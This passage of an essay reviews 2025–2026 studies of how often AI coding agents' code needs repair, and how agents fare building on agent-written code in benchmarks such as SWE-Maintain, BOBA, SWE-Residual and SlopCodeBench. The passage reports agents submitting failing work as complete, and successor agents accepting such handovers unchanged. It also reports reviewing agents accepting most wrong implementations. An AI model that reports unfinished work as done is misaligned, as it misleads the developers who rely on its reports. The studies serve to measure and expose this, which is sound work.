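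The evidence from individual pull requests is no clearer. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, across all agent merges, those that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and drawn fewer comments. Within a single repository, however, a merge with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. This doesn't mean that review causes defects, because reviewers comment most on changes that are already going badly, and such changes also tend to fail later. The finding may be most useful as a warning sign, since an agent's pull request that needed many rounds of work deserves a closer look before the merge.

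To measure how many defects review prevents, a team would have to choose at random which agent changes get a reviewer. A company could do this with its low-risk changes, but none of these studies did.

Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code rose by ten percentage points, the odds that a commit in the following month was a repair rose by about 8%. The increase was much the same for repairs by people. Agents' code could need more fixing, but a project could also gain both agent code and repair work as it leaves the prototype stage.

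In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after projects adopted Cursor. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in projects without the tool from the change in projects that adopted it. If code warnings rose by 50 in adopting projects and by 20 in the others over the same months, the estimated effect of the tool would be 30. According to Xia and Miller's summary, development in the 807 adopting projects sped up only temporarily, while complexity and warnings rose and stayed high, which eventually slowed the projects down.

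This result is close to what Belady and Lehman predicted for a team that skips anti-regressive work. The study also has the strongest design of any here, because it controls for differences between projects that don't change over time. It can't rule out the effect of something else that changed when a project adopted the tool, such as a push to ship a new product. Complexity scores and warnings aren't defects, and complexity measures have generally added little beyond a count of lines, so the loss of speed is harder to dismiss than the changes in those measures.

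### Why the studies disagree

The table sets the main results side by side. A figure above 1 means that the event was more common for agents.

| Study | Unit | Event | Agents relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commit | Came just before a person's bug fix | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commit | Reverted | 0.18 to 1.34 |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | Pull request | Reverted within 90 days | About 0.5 (Codex) to 1.3 (Devin) |
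| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Pull request | Traced as the origin of a bug | Slightly below 1 |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | Pull request | Confirmed fix within 30 days | 1.62 (odds) |
| Xia and Miller | Line | Changed by a bug fix | 1.51 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Line | Changed for any reason | 0.83 |

Counting defects per commit instead of per pull request can reverse a comparison between agents and people. Suppose each group merges 100 pull requests, with agents averaging five commits per pull request and people two. If 15 of the agents' pull requests and 10 of the people's introduce one defect each, agents have more defects per pull request (0.15 versus 0.10) but fewer per commit (0.03 versus 0.05).

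| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 100 |
| Commits | 500 | 200 |
| Lines added | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Defects introduced | 15 | 10 |
| Defects per 100 commits | 3 | 5 |
| Defects per 100 pull requests | 15 | 10 |
| Defects per 10,000 lines | 5 | 5 |

Agents have the lower rate per commit, people have the lower rate per pull request, and the rates per line are equal. If each pull request fixes one defect, the pull-request row gives b, which is 0.15 for agents and 0.10 for people. The rate per commit depends partly on how a project groups its changes. Many projects squash each pull request into one commit when they merge it. If this project started to do that, the agents' rate per commit would jump from 3% to 15% although the code was the same. Among real agents, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that Devin's pull requests had more commits than people's and Codex's had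 fewer, so a rate per commit makes Devin look better and Codex look worse.

Dividing by size can mislead in the same way. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, files changed by Claude Code received nearly as many follow-up commits as files changed by people. When the counts were divided by pull request size, Claude Code's median was about a tenth of the human median. Claude Code's pull requests were larger than people's in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' sample, so at least part of its advantage may come from dividing by a larger number.

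In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much the choice of method affects the results by analysing their data in 88 ways. In most analyses, code from Copilot and the other agents that developers supervise closely appeared to last longer than human-written code. For Devin, the result depended on the method. Its hazard ratio across repositories was 0.90 when every line counted equally, 1.19 when every pull request did, and 1.56 when every block of adjacent lines did. A single pull request held 41.7% of Devin's lines, and developers had changed few of them.

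**Exposure time.** The studies follow changes for anywhere from 30 days to a year, and the length matters because the difference between agents and people changes over time. In the survival data, agents' lines did no better than people's in the first two weeks but clearly better after three months. A longer minimum period also changes which pull requests are in the sample. When Rahman and colleagues kept only those with at least eight months of data, Devin's ratio per line rose from 0.90 to 1.70. It rose because the rule excluded newer pull requests, including the huge one, not because of the longer follow-up.

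Estimates of how often agents' code needs bug fixes depend on how commits are labelled. Keyword searches pick up commits that repair nothing, such as one that restyled 128 lines of Devin's code under a message beginning with "fix:". Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. Agents' code needed fewer bug fixes than people's when they labelled commits mainly by keyword (a ratio of 0.68) and more when language models did the labelling (1.37), but neither ratio differed significantly from 1. After they corrected the models' labels for known errors, about 24% of later changes were bug fixes, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

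All the pull-request studies that count later defects exclude pull requests that reviewers rejected. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimate the chance of a merge at 84% for Claude Code and 43% for Devin. Projects merged about 85% of people's pull requests. If reviewers reject the worst work, Devin's merged changes look better than its typical output. This bias doesn't matter to a team with equally strict reviewers, since only merged changes can harm its users. A team that merges almost everything can expect worse results than the studies report.

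Developers don't assign work to agents at random. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents most often handled documentation, dependencies and tests, which may carry less risk than core logic. Comparing changes of the same type corrects for this a little. In the survival study, supervised agents kept their advantage over people within the same repository and type of task. But one fix may correct a label while another takes a week of work on a timing fault, and no study measures this difference in difficulty.

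Studies that identify agents by different traces get different samples. Codex is the largest agent by pull requests in AIDev but is rarely detected in commits, and Claude Code shows the opposite pattern. Pull requests also contain more feature work and commits more maintenance, a difference that appears even within one agent. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of Devin's labelled pull requests but only 21% of its labelled commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

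The labels are also imperfect. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. Agents had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, agents and people had shared the work in 22%, people had done it all in 6%, and the rest were unclear. The human group also includes AI-written code, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. If agents had written a quarter of the "human" pull requests in the worked example, the measured human rate would be 11.25% instead of 10%, and the agents' excess would shrink from 50% to 33%.

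Some apparent differences may be statistical noise. Lines in one repository often change together, so a thousand lines rewritten by one commit are closer to one observation than to a thousand. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed developers changing Devin's code sooner than people's. When they accounted for the grouping, only 3 did, about as many as random labels would produce. Devin's code could still be less durable than people's. Only 31 repositories contained both kinds, so the comparison within repositories could not have detected a difference smaller than threefold.

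Studies also disagree about who maintains agent-written code because they count different changes and define maintenance differently. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also opened most of the confirmed fixes. Rahman and colleagues counted every later commit that changed agents' code, including new features, and found that people made 87.7% of them. Both findings can be true if agents fix their own recent mistakes and people do the other maintenance.

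### What the comparisons imply for defects per fix

The two studies that looked most directly for repairs, *Who Finishes the Job?* and the one by Xia and Miller, both estimate that agent-written changes need roughly 50% to 60% more repairs than human-written ones. They used different data and different units, so their agreement is some evidence for that estimate. The measures that favour agents count every kind of change, miss agents' repairs of their own work, or use a tracing tool too noisy to detect a gap of that size. The best guess for the agents of 2025 and early 2026 is therefore a moderate excess of repairs, though the re-analysis with keyword labels shows how easily the direction of the difference can change.

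If agents' fixes are 1.6 times as likely as people's to introduce a defect, the human range for b of 0.07 to 0.25 becomes about 0.11 to 0.40. At 0.40, each original defect eventually takes 1.67 fixes, compared with 1.33 at 0.25. The top of the confidence interval in *Who Finishes the Job?* is a factor of 2.39, which raises a b of 0.25 to 0.60 and the number of fixes to 2.5. To reach break-even, a b of 1, agents' fixes would have to be four times as likely as people's to introduce a defect in the most fragile human-maintained code, and fourteen times as likely in the best. No average in these studies is close to either ratio.

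This estimate assumes that a ratio for all changes also holds for fixes, but none of the studies calculated the ratio for fixes alone. Features are generally riskier than fixes, and agents' pull requests contain more feature work than people's, so part of the excess may come from the mix of tasks. On the other hand, an agent's limited view of the program might do the most harm when it fixes somebody else's code.

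An average over popular open-source projects is also a poor guide to any one codebase. Xia and Miller found that nearly all the variation in their ratios reflected real differences between projects rather than chance. A project with attentive maintainers could be on one side of the average, and a project that merges agents' work without reading it could be on the other side, much closer to break-even.

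None of the studies measures b. Doing so would require selecting agents' defect fixes, following each for the same length of time, and counting the new defects it introduced. *Who Finishes the Job?* counts merges that needed a repair of any kind, and it counts a merge with three defects only once. The line-based studies count changed lines, so they may count one defect forty times. Xia and Miller's dataset already has most of what a direct estimate would need, since it records the purpose of every commit and the later commit that changed each of its lines. Researchers could select the agents' bug fixes and count the later bug fixes that changed the same lines. Like SZZ, that count would miss repairs that only add code or that change a different file.

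## Testing whether agents do worse on code that agents wrote

In real repositories, agents' changes have needed roughly 50% to 60% more repairs than people's. But developers chose which tasks to give agents, so that comparison can't show whether agents' code is also harder to build on. Researchers can test that by giving the same agent the same task twice and changing only the code it starts from.

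### One task, two starting points

Suppose a person and an agent each write the date function for the office program. A second agent then tries to make each version accept dates with the year first, working on them separately under the same instructions and limits. The same hidden tests score both results. If the second agent succeeds more often on the human versions over many such tasks, something about agent-written code makes it harder to change.

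Comparing one run from human-written code with one from agent-written code shows little, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from identical code. For example, in 100 tasks an agent might succeed from both versions in 50, only from the human version in 12, only from the agent version in 7, and from neither in 31. Its resolve rate, the share of tasks in which its change passes the required tests, would be 62% from human code and 57% from agent code. The five-point gap comes entirely from the 19 tasks in which the agent succeeded from only one version, and some of those would have had mixed results even if both runs had started from the same code. Researchers can measure that noise by running the agent twice from identical code.

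Agents could do worse on agent-written code because its structure is poor, with logic in the wrong place or more of it than the job needs. The code could also contain defects that nobody noticed before the next task began. A team would respond to poor structure by restructuring the code, and to unnoticed defects by running more tests. Belady and Lehman's law of increasing entropy is about structure, while the arithmetic of defects per fix is only about defects. Three experiments from 2026 offer evidence on which problem makes agents do worse, but their results don't fully agree.

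### A gap in code that passes its tests

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, describe a method called CodeThread that turns a benchmark task into two steps. They used 1,377 tasks from 78 repositories in ten languages. For each task, they deleted the bodies of the functions it concerned and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed every test of existing behaviour and still failed the tests for the task itself, so that the task remained unsolved. The same model then attempted the original task starting from its own version and, separately, from the human one.

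The table shows the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when a model started from agent code instead of human code. It includes only tasks for which all four models produced a usable first version.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (bug fixes) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual (bug fixes) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
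| SWE-Bench Pro (longer, multi-file changes) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (new features) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Scores fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Some of the other drops amount to only one or two tasks. The FeatBench row covers 16 tasks, so GPT-5's 12.5-point drop is two tasks, and each 3.1-point difference in the Multilingual row is one task. Averaged across the models, scores fell by 4.1 points on bug fixes, 6.3 on new features and 8.2 on restructuring.

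Patel and colleagues ran each combination once, so they had no direct measure of noise. But noise should favour both sides equally, and it didn't. Of the 454 pairs with mixed results, the human version won 64%. (*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes what appears to be the same experiment, so it isn't a second confirmation. It reports that agent code does worse "consistently", which is too strong for a table with three gains and a tie.)

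They then used a logistic regression to find which features of the code predicted the winner of a mixed pair. Four of the features were standard metrics of the starting code, each calculated as the agent's value minus the human's. An odds ratio of 1 means that a feature doesn't predict the winner, and a ratio above 1 means that higher values of the feature favour the human version.

| Feature of the agent's starting code | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
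|---|---|---|
| Extra paths through the code (cyclomatic complexity) | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Extra nesting (cognitive complexity) | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Extra operators and operands (Halstead volume) | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| Extra lines | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Changed input validation or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |

None of the four metrics helped explain the results, much as complexity metrics had added nothing to the record of past changes in the telephone exchange. Only one size measure mattered, which was how many more lines the agent added during the second step when it started from agent code (1.88), but those extra lines are a result of the starting code rather than a property of it. Human versions also won more often on easier tasks. All the features together explained little of the variation.

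The feature that did predict failures covers cases where the agent's version checks inputs differently, silently substitutes a default, or handles errors differently. In one C program, the human version of a function returns zero if an operation fails, so the calling code can detect the failure. The agent's version checks the error message for certain words and, if they appear, prints the error and continues. The tests of existing behaviour didn't cover this difference, but a test in the second step did. The date function could fail in the same way if it returned today's date for "04/25/2026" instead of stopping with an error, and it would still pass every test on valid dates.

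A language model assigned these labels. A person checked 50 of them and agreed with 48 on whether the change concerned inputs or errors, and a different model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70. The link to the later failures is weaker. Patel and colleagues examined 262 pairs in which the human version won and the agent's first version had differed from it in more than style. The difference remained after the second step in 86% of these pairs, but the failing test could be traced to it in only 21%. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the failure had some other, unidentified cause.

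### Inherited test failures

CodeThread discards starting code that fails its tests, but a company that lets agents work unsupervised has no such filter. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept failing code in their study, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own, in a fresh session each time. Testing five agent systems with two models each produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

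The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own earlier work (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. Both settings start from identical code at the first task, so the difference there measures noise. It was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so noise doesn't explain the later losses of 4.0 points at the second task and 7.2 at the third.

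The loss was 14.0 points on a stricter score, which counts a task as done only if all the tests from earlier tasks also pass. Pan and colleagues then separated the pairs by whether the agent's starting code had an inherited test failure, meaning that a test of earlier behaviour was already failing when the next task began.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Done, with earlier tests passing: from developers' code | From agent's own code | Difference (points) | Difference on the new task alone (points) |
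|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |

Most of the 21.9-point loss follows from how the strict score works. If an agent fails the first task and nobody fixes it, the second and third tasks also fail, however well the agent does them. The agents couldn't see the failing tests, and nobody had asked them to fix earlier work. The 7.6-point loss on the new task alone is better evidence of harm, because an old failure doesn't automatically cause it.

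In the other group, the loss nearly disappears. After removing a few tasks that earlier changes had already solved or that they couldn't check, Pan and colleagues concluded that agent code that passes its earlier tests carries a disadvantage of at most half a point. That limit applies only to the strict score. On the new task alone, the interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6, so a loss nearly as large as CodeThread's average for bug fixes is still possible.

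No tested property of an agent's earlier change predicted trouble, including its extra lines, its complexity and the number of other parts that depend on it, though the test was based on only 36 failures. The agent was more likely to gain from its own history when its earlier change had touched functions that the next task also needed to modify.

In 28% of inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change, so the code was missing a feature rather than broken. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. In another 26%, a name, attribute or list of inputs didn't match what the tests expected, though some of that code may have been good. For example, an agent fails if the hidden tests call a function by the developers' name for it and the agent chose a different one. When Pan and colleagues kept only the failures where code ran but gave wrong results, the loss on the new task was still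 4.4 points, so mismatched names can't account for all of it.

### A repair to only part of a file

An agent's code can also pass the tests for two tasks in a row and still cause a problem in the third. One of the SWE-Maintain projects, parse_crontab, reads schedules for recurring jobs. The first task was to make it work under Python 3, which had dropped a Python 2 function called "xrange". The project's developers defined "xrange" once at the top of the file, so any code in the file could use it. The agent instead rewrote the lines inside the one function the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next.

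Later code in the file used "xrange" again. The third task was to accept "-sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' version, but when it started from its own, 8 of the 10 tests failed because "xrange" was undefined in code unrelated to the task.

This is a structural fault, because the agent put a repair that the whole file needed into one function, as the hurried developer did with the date swap in the accounts module. SWE-Maintain's averages seem to rule out this kind of fault. But the example is a little unfair to the agent, because the developers had written the later code for a file that already defined "xrange". In a working project, whoever added that code to the agent's version would probably have seen the error the first time they ran it.

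### Twenty requests in a row

Real programs go through many more than three tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from 140 Python projects. Each request opened a new conversation and started from the code the previous one had left. After every request, hidden tests checked whether it had worked, but the agent never learned the result. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed all the tests.

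The agents completed 95% of requests counted individually but only 51% of chains of 20 requests. Ordinary compounding could produce this drop even if agent-written code were excellent code to build on. An agent with a constant 5% chance of failing each request would complete all 20 without a failure only 36% of the time. The agents in the study completed 39% of chains with no missed request or broken test along the way. The 51% is higher because it includes chains in which an agent's later work happened to repair earlier mistakes.

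Cuadron and Gupta ran other comparisons that do separate the causes. In one, an agent implemented the earlier requests itself, retrying until each passed the hidden tests. It then attempted the next request starting from its own code and, separately, from the developers' code. Across eleven models, scores averaged one point lower when the agent started from its own code. Only three models had a loss clearly different from zero, and those losses were 3 to 4 points. However, the comparison leaves out many difficult cases, because in 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, the agent never produced code that passed all the checks.

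In another comparison, they let the agent continue after it had submitted a request as complete but its code had failed the hidden tests. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, not inherited failures. Because the requests that follow a failure might simply be harder, they also ran the same requests starting from the developers' code for three models.

| Model | Next request fails after a success | Next request fails after an unnoticed failure | Same requests as in the previous column, from developers' code |
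|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Much of the increase for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came from harder requests. The remaining gap for Fable 5 is 8.7 points, with an interval that includes zero. The other two models have gaps of 15.0 and 19.4 points, with intervals that exclude zero. For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, an unnoticed failure therefore roughly doubled the chance that the next request would fail. For Kimi K3, it more than quadrupled that chance.

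Failures also became more common as unrepaired defects accumulated. Fable 5 failed 8% of requests when no earlier defect was open, 13% with one, 36% with two and 66% with four. Across the five models tested, each additional defect multiplied the odds of failure by 1.7 to 2.3. Chains with many open defects come mostly from difficult projects, so these figures overstate the effect of the defects themselves.

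In the most convincing test, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent after a failed request only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to fix the code. Agents repaired 29% to 45% of the failures, and after a repair the next request failed no more often than after a success. The repaired failures were probably the easier ones, so a fairer comparison includes every failure after which the agent got the message, repaired or not. In that comparison, the next request failed 6 to 11 percentage points less often than without the message. Sending the message after every failed request raised chain completion from 51% to 59%.

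A language model classified 44% of the first failures in a chain as regressions. In nearly nine out of ten regressions with a broken test, the agent had broken behaviour from an earlier request in the same chain. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to extend a feature and searched the project's history for anything that depended on its current behaviour. It found that the feature had only just been added and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. But GPT-5.6 had added the feature itself for an earlier request, and two of that request's tests then failed.

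If the same pattern holds for defect fixes, b isn't constant. In these chains, the risk rose with the number of defects already open, so b could rise as a team's backlog grows, even if its agents and procedures stay the same.

### Why unnoticed failures stay in place

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a new agent could find and fix the faults in 198 pieces of work that an earlier agent had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. The new agent received the original request and the earlier agent's code, with no hint that anything was wrong. On the 165 cases involving code repositories, each of five models had a resolve rate 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when it started the same tasks from scratch.

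The median piece of inherited work already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, and in just over half the cases only one to three tests still failed. But the new agents mostly reviewed and kept the earlier changes, and rarely edited files that the earlier agent had left alone. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. One agent read the inherited changes, ran the project's own tests and submitted without editing a file, although it had passed all 11 of the tests that the inherited work failed when it started from scratch.

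The earlier agents in this study ran on cheaper open-weight models, and the new agent was redoing the same task rather than starting the next one. The results may therefore exaggerate the harm to an ordinary follow-up task. They are still good evidence that an agent's confident handover doesn't replace a check, because the next agent tends to believe it.

Review by a second agent is unreliable. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, ten models reviewed pairs of implementations of the same request, one right and one wrong, and judged correctly 53% of the time. Seven of the models accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, but most of those tests didn't distinguish the right version from the wrong one.

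### Whether structure or unnoticed defects do the damage

SWE-Maintain and BOBA both suggest that agents do worse on agent-written code because of unnoticed defects. In both, most of the loss disappears once the inherited code passes its tests. CodeThread's results are harder to explain this way, because all of its starting code passes the existing tests and a gap remains.

One explanation for the gap is that code can pass its tests and still be broken. The agent's changes to error handling in CodeThread were, in effect, defects that no existing test covered, rather than examples of poor structure. This explains some of the gap, but Patel and colleagues could trace only about a fifth of the failures to such changes.

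The models may explain more of the difference between the two results. CodeThread used models from 2025 and early 2026, while BOBA included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026. Newer models may write better code or cope better with bad code. But Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, both fairly recent, still lost 3 to 4 points on their own verified code in BOBA, so the improvement isn't uniform.

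Size is the explanation that matters most to somebody with a large codebase. The median project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median in BOBA had 424 lines of code when its first chain began. An agent can read a program of that size in full, so it hardly matters whether related code is in one file or six. It may not be able to read all of something like Mozilla's 561-file Core. CodeThread found an average loss of 6.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer changes to professional codebases, compared with 3.8 on SWE-Bench Verified. But GPT-5 lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, so this evidence is only suggestive.

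CodeThread also gave agents little opportunity to damage a program's structure, because they filled in the bodies of functions whose names, inputs and positions people had already chosen. An agent working alone decides where new code goes and which modules depend on which, and those decisions affect coupling. No experiment covered here compares how people and agents make those decisions in a large program.

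The experiments are also too short to show gradual decay. CodeThread has two steps and SWE-Maintain has three. BOBA has 20, but in the median chain only about six requests built on one another in sequence, judged by whether later changes used functions, classes or modules introduced by earlier ones. In the telephone exchange, signs of decay accumulated over seven years. If poor structure makes each change slightly harder, the effect would barely show after a few steps, whereas a wrong result shows up in the next test.

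The hidden tests add some uncertainty to every figure. In BOBA, a second model reran 1,733 doubtful failures and concluded that in 795 of them, about a sixth of all 4,787 failures, the test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. Cuadron and Gupta had already removed 14 chains whose tests assumed details of the developers' code that the requests didn't mention. An agent is more likely to match such details when it starts from the developers' code, so these tests make agent code look like a worse starting point than it is.

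For a small or medium-sized project, the evidence favours spending the next hour on tests of earlier behaviour rather than on restructuring. The company should run all its old tests before an agent starts a new task, not only those related to the task. In a large codebase, this is still worth doing first because it takes little effort. But even if every test passes, the structure may not be sound, as none of these experiments could have detected a slow decline.

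### Copying vulnerabilities that are already there

An agent can also introduce a defect by imitating one already in the code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, using 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. For each task, they removed a piece of code where a memory-safety flaw had once existed and asked agents to write it again from a short description. Agents did this in two copies of the project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere contained the necessary check, for example that a position lies within the available memory.

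Agents produced a secure version 35.4 percentage points less often, on average, when the similar code was insecure. This happened with every model, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In a second set of 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application beside others that it didn't depend on. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it. Instructions to follow the project's existing style increased the copying of insecure code, while security warnings reduced it but didn't stop it.

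When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. Every piece of code in this test was vulnerable, so it couldn't measure how often the agents would raise false alarms, and the result doesn't necessarily contradict the poor reviewing in BOBA. When asked to explain their choices, agents attributed the vulnerable code to another place in the project 76.5% of the time. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence, but the comparison between the two copies supports this one.

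In Belady and Lehman's 1976 growth model, defects that agents copy from existing code belong with F, the defects introduced per hour of work, rather than D m, the defects that existing modules produce simply by being there. However long insecure code stays in a program, it is copied only when an agent writes something similar. F then depends on how much of the existing code is faulty, not on how much code there is, so two programs of equal size could have very different values of F. Secure code could also lower F, whereas D m can only add defects.

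A small extension of the model, not one that Sun and colleagues propose, gives an idea of how much copying could matter. Let v be the share of similar places in a program that are vulnerable. Suppose new code of the same kind is vulnerable with probability

p + k v

where p is the chance when all the existing examples are secure, and k is the extra chance when all of them are insecure. If agents keep adding such code and nobody repairs any of it, v settles at the level where new code is exactly as vulnerable as the old:

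v = p / (1 − k)

With an invented p of 10% and the C and C++ result of k = 0.354, v settles at about 15.5%, so copying increases the number of vulnerabilities by a little over half. The factor 1/(1 − k) has the same form as the sum for fixes that introduce new defects. If k were only 3.4 points, as in the web applications, v would settle at 10.4% and copying would hardly matter. The C and C++ figure is probably too high for ordinary work, since Sun and colleagues chose places with a known flaw and similar code nearby. They also tested only contexts in which the similar code was all secure or all insecure, so the linear relationship between those extremes is an assumption.

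Copying also makes incomplete repairs more harmful. If a developer adds the missing check in one place but not in five similar places, an agent looking for an example to follow will most likely find one of the five without it.

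## Following agent-maintained code over many changes

Copied faults and unnoticed failures have more time to accumulate when an agent extends the same program for months. The experiments with paired starting points were too short to show what happens to quality over that time. It could fall by a similar amount with every change, fall at first and then level off, or hold steady until the program reaches some size or age and then collapse. A team can plan for a steady decline but would need advance warning to cope with a collapse.

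### How the structure of a growing program changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured the structure of code at every stage of its growth. The latest version tests 15 models on 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from a description. At each later one, it starts a new conversation and extends its own code to meet new requirements. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text, then adds support for JavaScript and C++ files, and then adds searches based on the code's structure. The descriptions specify only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal design, which CodeThread didn't allow.

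Their first measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which rises by one with each decision in a function. Each function f has a mass that also depends on its source lines of code (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

Suppose the office program has a date function (CC 4, 16 lines), a reminder function (CC 6, 25 lines) and a login function (CC 10, 36 lines). Their masses are 16, 30 and 60, and erosion is 0 because no function's CC exceeds the cutoff. If a developer adds one decision to the login function without lengthening it, its mass rises to 66 and erosion jumps to 66/112, or 0.59. A sudden jump in erosion in a small program may therefore come from the cutoff.

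The second measure is verbosity, the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

A line that does both counts once. One wasteful pattern is "a < b and b < c", which Python programmers can shorten to "a < b < c".

On one problem, a tool for managing computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function with a CC of 13. The function grew more complex at every checkpoint, and by the eighth and last it had 240 lines and a CC of 92. The agent had written the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of one shared helper.

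Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents with 473 human-maintained Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each. The agents' code had a mean verbosity of 0.44, while the human median was about 0.16. Erosion rose by 0.0264 per checkpoint in the agents' code and by 0.0053 in the human projects. Verbosity rose by 0.0144 and 0.0022, respectively.

The gap in erosion level is large, but the gap in speed depends on what counts as a step. An agent's step, or checkpoint, is one set of new requirements for a small program. A human step is the distance between two sampled commits, which can cover months. Sampling ten times as many commits would have cut the human rate per step to about a tenth. Human code also erodes, but over a much longer history. At the human rate, erosion rises by about 0.15 over a full set of 30 samples, and the erosion of an agent's code rises by nearly that much in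 six checkpoints.

Some widely quoted figures come from the first version of the study, which had 20 problems, 93 checkpoints, 11 models and 48 human projects. The best model in that version, Claude Opus 4.6, fully passed 17.2% of checkpoints, where a full pass requires all earlier tests to pass too. In the latest version the same model passes 9.7%, and GPT 5.5 leads with 14.8%. The first version also reported that human code "stays flat". In the latest version's larger sample, 68% of the human projects with enough history ended more verbose than they began, with a median increase of 36%, up from 25% in the first version.

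Verbosity scores from different versions aren't comparable. The first version searched for 137 wasteful patterns, while the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's funders, lists 205 distinct rules. Opus 4.6 has a verbosity score of 0.318 on the leaderboard and 0.44 in the latest paper. Its erosion scores nearly agree, at 0.737 and 0.75 respectively.

### Cleaner code and the next checkpoint

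Since agents' code gets more complex, a team might tell them to write it more carefully. Orlanski and colleagues tried two such prompts in the first version. One banned oversized functions, needless error checks and similar habits, and the other required a plan before any code. The first prompt cut initial verbosity by about a third for both GPT 5.3 Codex and GPT 5.4, but verbosity and erosion then rose at about the same rate as without it. If the instructions lower a program's starting verbosity from 0.30 to 0.20, and verbosity rises by 0.0144 per checkpoint, the program is back at 0.30 after about seven checkpoints, though still less verbose than it would have been without the instructions.

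The instructions didn't make the programs work better either, as neither prompt consistently changed any of the pass rates. In the latest version, GPT 5.5 passed the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints with a plain prompt and 24.0% with either of the careful ones, while GPT 5.4 did slightly better with the careful prompts. The prompt that banned bad habits also raised GPT 5.4's cost per checkpoint by about 25%.

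A more direct test is whether eroded code makes the next checkpoint fail. Erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with the next checkpoint's pass rate, which is close to zero, while the number of lines had a stronger one, at −0.212. Size also predicted the cost of the next checkpoint (0.502) much better than erosion did (0.167). Squaring those correlations shows that size accounts for about 25% of the variation in cost and erosion for about 3%. As in the telephone exchange, a structural score adds little to what a team can learn from a simpler count. These programs are small, though, and erosion might matter more in one that an agent can't read in full.

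### How often later work breaks earlier features

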